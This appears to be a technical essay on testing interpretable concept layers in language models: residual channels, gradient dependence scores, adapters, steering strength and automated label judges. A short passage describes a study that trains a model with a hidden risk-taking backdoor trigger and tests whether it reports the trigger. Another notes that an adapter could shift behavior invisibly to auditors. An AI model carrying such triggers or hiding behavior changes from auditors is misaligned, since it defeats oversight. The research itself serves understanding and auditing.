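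Each unnamed unit added to a residual channel passes one more number to the output layer, so predictions improve as the channel gets wider. Once the channel has as many units as the hidden state has entries, it can copy the whole hidden state, and the output layer can make its predictions without using the named units.

Joint training encourages the model to predict through the residual channel instead of the named units. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss on the correct token's logit has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. If the named units alone give the token a probability of 0.3, the magnitude is 0.7. If the residual channel has already raised the probability to 0.95, the magnitude is only 0.05, and the named units almost stop learning.

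Sun and colleagues responded by training the unnamed units to hide the concepts from a classifier. Barbiero and colleagues let the residual channel use any information it likes but stop it from influencing how the named part learns. They call this isolation. If F(c) is the prediction from the concepts and r is the residual's contribution, they train the two parts on separate losses:

loss for the concept part: L(F(c), y)

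loss for the residual: L(sg[F(c)] + r, y)

Here sg means stop-gradient, which treats F(c) as a constant, so the second loss changes only the residual. Switching off the residual after training therefore gives exactly the same model as training on concepts alone.

They also want consistency, meaning that an intervention should change the full model's logits and the concept part's logits by the same amount. In the earlier toy bottleneck, setting "indoors" to 0 lowered the logit for "cat" by 0.8. Consistency requires the same drop when the residual is on.

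But the same change in a logit can have very different effects on the probability. If "cat" and "dog" are the only options, the drop of 0.8 lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.69 to 0.50 in the concept part. If the residual adds 5 to the logit for "dog", the same drop lowers it from 0.015 to 0.007. The full model is perfectly consistent, yet the concept has almost no effect on its output.

### Four ways to treat the residual

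Barbiero and colleagues compared these designs on text by training five language models from scratch, one ordinary and four with concept layers. All five used the same small GPT-2-style backbone, with four layers and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens, and were trained on text based on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. The concept models had 623 automatically extracted concepts and a linear output layer. The Steerling-like model follows Steerling-8B's design and uses extra training losses to keep its residual from interfering with the concepts.

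The ordinary model has 4.21 million parameters. In the table, "effect" is how much an intervention on a concept changes the next-token distribution on average, compared with the model without a residual.

| Residual | Parameters | Perplexity | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.92M | more than 10 times the ordinary model's | baseline |
| Unconstrained | 9.78M | within a small factor of the ordinary model's | about a third |
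| Steerling-like | 6.07M | within a small factor of the ordinary model's | weakest of the four |
| Isolated | 6.02M | lowest of the four | about two-thirds |

All four models predicted the concepts accurately. Two of the models with a residual, the unconstrained and the isolated, scored slightly higher on ROC-AUC than the model without one. The unconstrained model would look excellent on label accuracy alone, even though its concepts had lost about two-thirds of their effect.

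Barbiero and colleagues also set groups of related concepts to 0 or 1 and measured the total probability of the tokens associated with each group. Switching a group on more than doubled this probability in the model without a residual and in the isolated model, and raised it less in the unconstrained model. The Steerling-like model had the sharpest contrast, with a probability close to zero when a group was suppressed, though it had the weakest average effect in the other test. Its results in both tests are hard to compare with those of the other models because interventions on it insert concept vectors into early layers, while interventions on the others change the concept values directly. A developer who mainly wants to suppress a topic might still prefer the Steerling-like model.

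The isolated design did best overall. Barbiero and colleagues suggest that it predicts better than the Steerling-like design because its residual can reuse concept information, while training the Steerling-like residual to avoid that information uses up some of its capacity.

They also conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models. Their results don't support such a strong claim. With its residual switched off, the isolated model's perplexity was about as high as that of the model without a residual. A tenfold rise in perplexity is 2.3 nats per token, so most of the improvement over the model without a residual came from unnamed units that nobody can interpret. Isolation protects what the named units have learned, but the model still needs the unnamed units to predict well.

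These models are also very small, and all were trained from scratch on very simple text. The comparison is useful evidence on how to treat a residual channel, but it can't show whether a LoRA adapter could achieve the same separation in a pretrained model.

### Measuring dependence with gradients

A gradient shows which small changes to an input would change an output. If a prediction depends only on the concepts, it can't respond to a change that leaves every concept value the same. Barbiero and colleagues turn this into a score:

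1 − ‖Q_cᵀQ_f‖² / rank

The columns of Q_c are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the directions that change the concepts, and the columns of Q_f are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those that change the prediction. The rank is the number of columns in Q_f. The score is 0 when every direction that changes the prediction also changes a concept, and 1 when none does. Suppose the only concept is the first entry of a two-entry input, and the prediction is the sum of both entries. Then the concept's direction is (1, 0), the prediction's is (0.71, 0.71), and the score is 0.5.

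When they applied this test to the written reasoning that a Qwen2.5 model gives with its answers, the score was above 0.8, so the answers depended on much that the reasoning didn't contain. For Steerling-8B, it fell below 0.1 with about 500 of the model's roughly 33,000 named concepts. However, Barbiero and colleagues left the unnamed concepts out of that calculation, so the result doesn't show how much the complete model relies on them. Five hundred concepts are also too many for a person to read for each token, and keeping only the 16 most active made the predictions worse.

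The test can't detect leakage. In the business and technology example, the prediction depends entirely on the value of "mentions a company", so the score would be a perfect 0.

### Finding a missing concept

Adding a missing concept to the list would be better than sending its information through unnamed units, but a developer first has to find out which concept is missing. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) look for contradictions between the concepts already on the list.

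They give the example of a person who believes the Earth is flat and describes positions by their distance from the North and South Poles. On the surface, moving towards one pole means moving away from the other, so the two concepts should always oppose each other. But a diver gets closer to both poles at once. This contradiction shows that depth is missing from the list of concepts.

To find such cases, Parisini and colleagues train an SAE and a concept bottleneck on the same hidden states. For two known concepts r and l and an SAE direction j, they compare the sign of the relation between r and l with the product of the signs of their relations to j. If r and l oppose each other but both decrease as j increases, the first sign is negative and the product is positive, so the three directions are "frustrated". The measure gives more weight to directions that affect the task. They estimate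 this effect from an ordinary classifier near its decision boundary.

In 50 simulations of each kind of Earth, the measure was significantly higher for the round one (p = 0.005), while ordinary geometric similarity didn't differ significantly between them (p = 0.12). Parisini and colleagues report that they could also detect frustration in real language and image tasks, and that adding the missing concept made the arrangement of the learned concepts more consistent. A person still has to interpret the direction the method finds.

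### What the adapter itself adds

The adapter is another unlabelled part of the model. At rank 64, the vector BAx it adds can point anywhere in a 64-dimensional space.

In practice, some adapters use almost none of this freedom, as Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *Resa*, found in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They trained rank-64 adapters on the MLP sublayers of Gemma 3 12B, using tasks in which a model learns something its training data never state outright:

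- In the risk task, the model learns always to choose the risky option, or always the safe one, in invented scenarios that don't say which is which. The test is whether it describes itself as risky or cautious.
- In the location task, it learns distances and directions from "City 12345" to other cities. The test is whether it can name the city.
- In the function task, it learns the outputs of a function with a random name. The test is whether it can say what the function does.
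- In the backdoor task, it learns to take risks only when a trigger appears. The test is whether it reports having a trigger.

For each task except the backdoor, they took the best adapter that changed a single layer and recorded the vector it added at 40 positions, half in a training example and half in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. They computed the cosine similarity of all 780 pairs of vectors. Ignoring the sign, the similarities were almost always close to 1. Each adapter was therefore adding multiples of one fixed vector, even on text unrelated to its task.

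They confirmed this by extracting the vector and adding it to the original model without the adapter. On the function task, this reproduced the adapter's learning in early layers, but less reliably and with worse generalisation. A vector trained from scratch matched or beat the adapter on every task except the backdoor. For the model trained to be cautious, the tokens most similar to the vector included "cautious", "lowering" and "reductions", so a person could partly read what the adapter had learned. The vectors for the other tasks were not readable this way, and separate training runs on the function task produced quite different vectors.

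If an adapter for a concept layer behaved like this, an auditor could check it fairly easily. An adapter placed before the concept layer would shift each concept value along a fixed line, and the auditor could compute the shift by multiplying the vector by the concept directions. An adapter placed after the concept layer would mostly push the output in a fixed direction whatever the concepts were, so the model's behavior would change without any sign of it in the concept values.

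This may not be true of the adapters that Chen and colleagues trained. The near-identical vectors came from single-layer adapters that each had only one fact or preference to learn. Adapters spread over all layers scored close to zero on the function and location tests, so they can't have learned the same useful vector for those tests. Even if each adapter in a stack added only one direction, the later layers would transform the sum in ways that depend on the text.

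Repairing an SAE also seems to need more than one vector. In an earlier example, an SAE rebuilt (1, 2) as (1.2, 1.5), and adding (−0.2, 0.5) would correct the error. If the error at the next token is exactly opposite, a constant vector can't correct both. Karvonen's finding that a rank-2 correction achieves more than half the benefit suggests that part of the repair is simple, but a rank-2 correction can still depend on the input. Measuring the same cosine similarities on an adapter trained for a concept layer would show how simple the repair is.

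The adapter's position also matters for the explanation. An adapter before the concept layer could learn to pack extra information into the units, as in the example with 0.91 and 0.93. The KL objective would reward this if it helped the later layers match the base model. The small SAEBench gains in Chen and colleagues' all-layer experiment don't suggest that this happened on a large scale, but those tests weren't designed to detect it.

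### What happens when an intervention gets stronger

Interventions are a better test than label accuracy, as Sun and colleagues showed with their generators. But a strong enough intervention in almost any direction will change what a model writes, so its strength has to be reasonable.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out what increasing the strength does. They take the average hidden state for texts that express a concept, subtract the average for other texts to get a direction v, and add αv to the model's hidden states. In a simplified model, this multiplies each token's probability by an exponential factor and then rescales the results:

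new probability of z ∝ p(z) e^{αM(z)}

M(z) measures how much more likely the token z is after texts with the concept than after texts without it. The same formula applies to a concept unit that feeds into a linear output layer, where α is the change in the unit's value and M(z) is the unit's weight for the token z.

Suppose a user steers towards joy, and the vocabulary has three tokens, with M equal to 0 for "the", 1 for "happy" and 2 for "joyful".

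| Strength α | "the" | "happy" | "joyful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.82 |

As the strength increases, the word "happy" first becomes more likely and then less likely, although it fits the concept. At higher strengths, almost all the probability goes to the token with the highest M, and the model repeats itself.

Small interventions also have a cost. If the simplified model has learned its training data perfectly, the rise in loss near zero is

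½ × (average variance of M) × α²

so doubling a small strength roughly quadruples the damage. Steering in the opposite direction does the same harm.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the theory on eleven language models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and twelve concepts, including joy, evil and mathematics. On a million tokens of web text, the loss rose as α moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off because the model rescales its hidden state before the output head. Once αv is much larger than everything else in the hidden state, the rescaled result depends almost entirely on v, and the model gives the same prediction for every prompt.

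They also measured MMLU scores while steering towards "evil", and the scores fell as the steering strength increased. This agrees with the loss results, but they ran this test on only one concept, so the size of the fall may differ for others.

Success at extreme strengths is therefore weak evidence about a concept layer. If the prompt no longer affects the output, the experiment shows only which tokens the direction v favours, not whether the model uses the concept when it reads ordinary text. Sun and colleagues set a unit to 100 and the others to 0 in their steering test, so it would help to know what values those units take on real text. Bing and Shao's failed search shows that values far outside the training range can produce nonsense.

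### Checking labels automatically

People can't check hundreds of thousands of labels, so researchers use other models, which make their own mistakes. Taimeskhanov and colleagues used Gemma 3 12B to judge whether generated text expressed the chosen concept. When they steered a small Gemma model towards "evil", the judgments showed an early rise that came mostly from loosely related words such as "cold" and "sad". Adding examples of sadness and gloomy imagery, marked as not evil, to the judge's instructions removed most of the false rise. When they tried other judges, the models trained to follow instructions mostly agreed with one another, but a small base model gave unreliable results.

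Barbiero and colleagues found a more basic problem with images. Three models that labellers often use could not correctly order copies of a handwritten digit with steadily increasing amounts of red. CLIP scored each image against the word "red", while Moondream2 and Qwen2 chose the redder of two images. The models mostly disagreed with each other, and all three orderings differed considerably from the correct one. Moondream2 and Qwen2 sometimes changed their answer when the two images swapped places.

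The fault seems to lie in how a model turns what it has encoded into an answer. Barbiero and colleagues took reference images in the correct order, matched each test image to the nearest one in Moondream2's internal representation, and used the reference order to rank the test images perfectly, with no further training. A developer could run a similar check on text by writing ten versions of a complaint, from mild to furious, and testing whether the "anger" unit rises from each version to the next.

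Checking whether a network orders the examples correctly can reveal mistakes that average error misses. In a synthetic experiment, the network with the lowest average error on the concept scores also made the most ordering mistakes.

### What an adequate test would combine

The first test is to switch off the residual channel and compare the loss from the named concepts alone with the losses of the full model and the base model. The opposite test is to hold the named units at their average values and leave the residual on. If the loss hardly changes in this second test, the concepts contribute little to the prediction. In a model trained with both parts together, switching off the residual may raise the loss further simply because the output layer was never trained without it. Isolated training avoids that problem.

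Interventions should then keep each unit within the range it takes on ordinary text. The developer can predict the change in the logits from the unit's weights, compare it with the actual change, and repeat the test with randomly chosen units as a control. Each test should also measure side effects at the same intervention strength, using the KL divergence on unrelated text or a benchmark score, for example. Setting the correct values by hand may also help, since this exposed the hidden code in the example with company names.

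The labels need a separate check on texts that the developer didn't use to train or name the units. These should include near misses, such as sad texts for "evil". An automated judge can grade most of the texts if people grade a random sample and the developer reports how often the judge agrees with them. Training a second model with nonsense names would show how much of the accuracy depends on the concepts' meaning. Barbiero and colleagues argue that formal properties, such as whether a prediction depends on the concepts, don't need a user study. But only a study with people can show whether they can use the concepts to predict what the model will do on a new input.

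Passing two of these tests doesn't make up for failing the third. The image classifiers whose units are labeled with Roman law terms have no residual channel, and changing one of those units would change the class scores, but the labels are meaningless.
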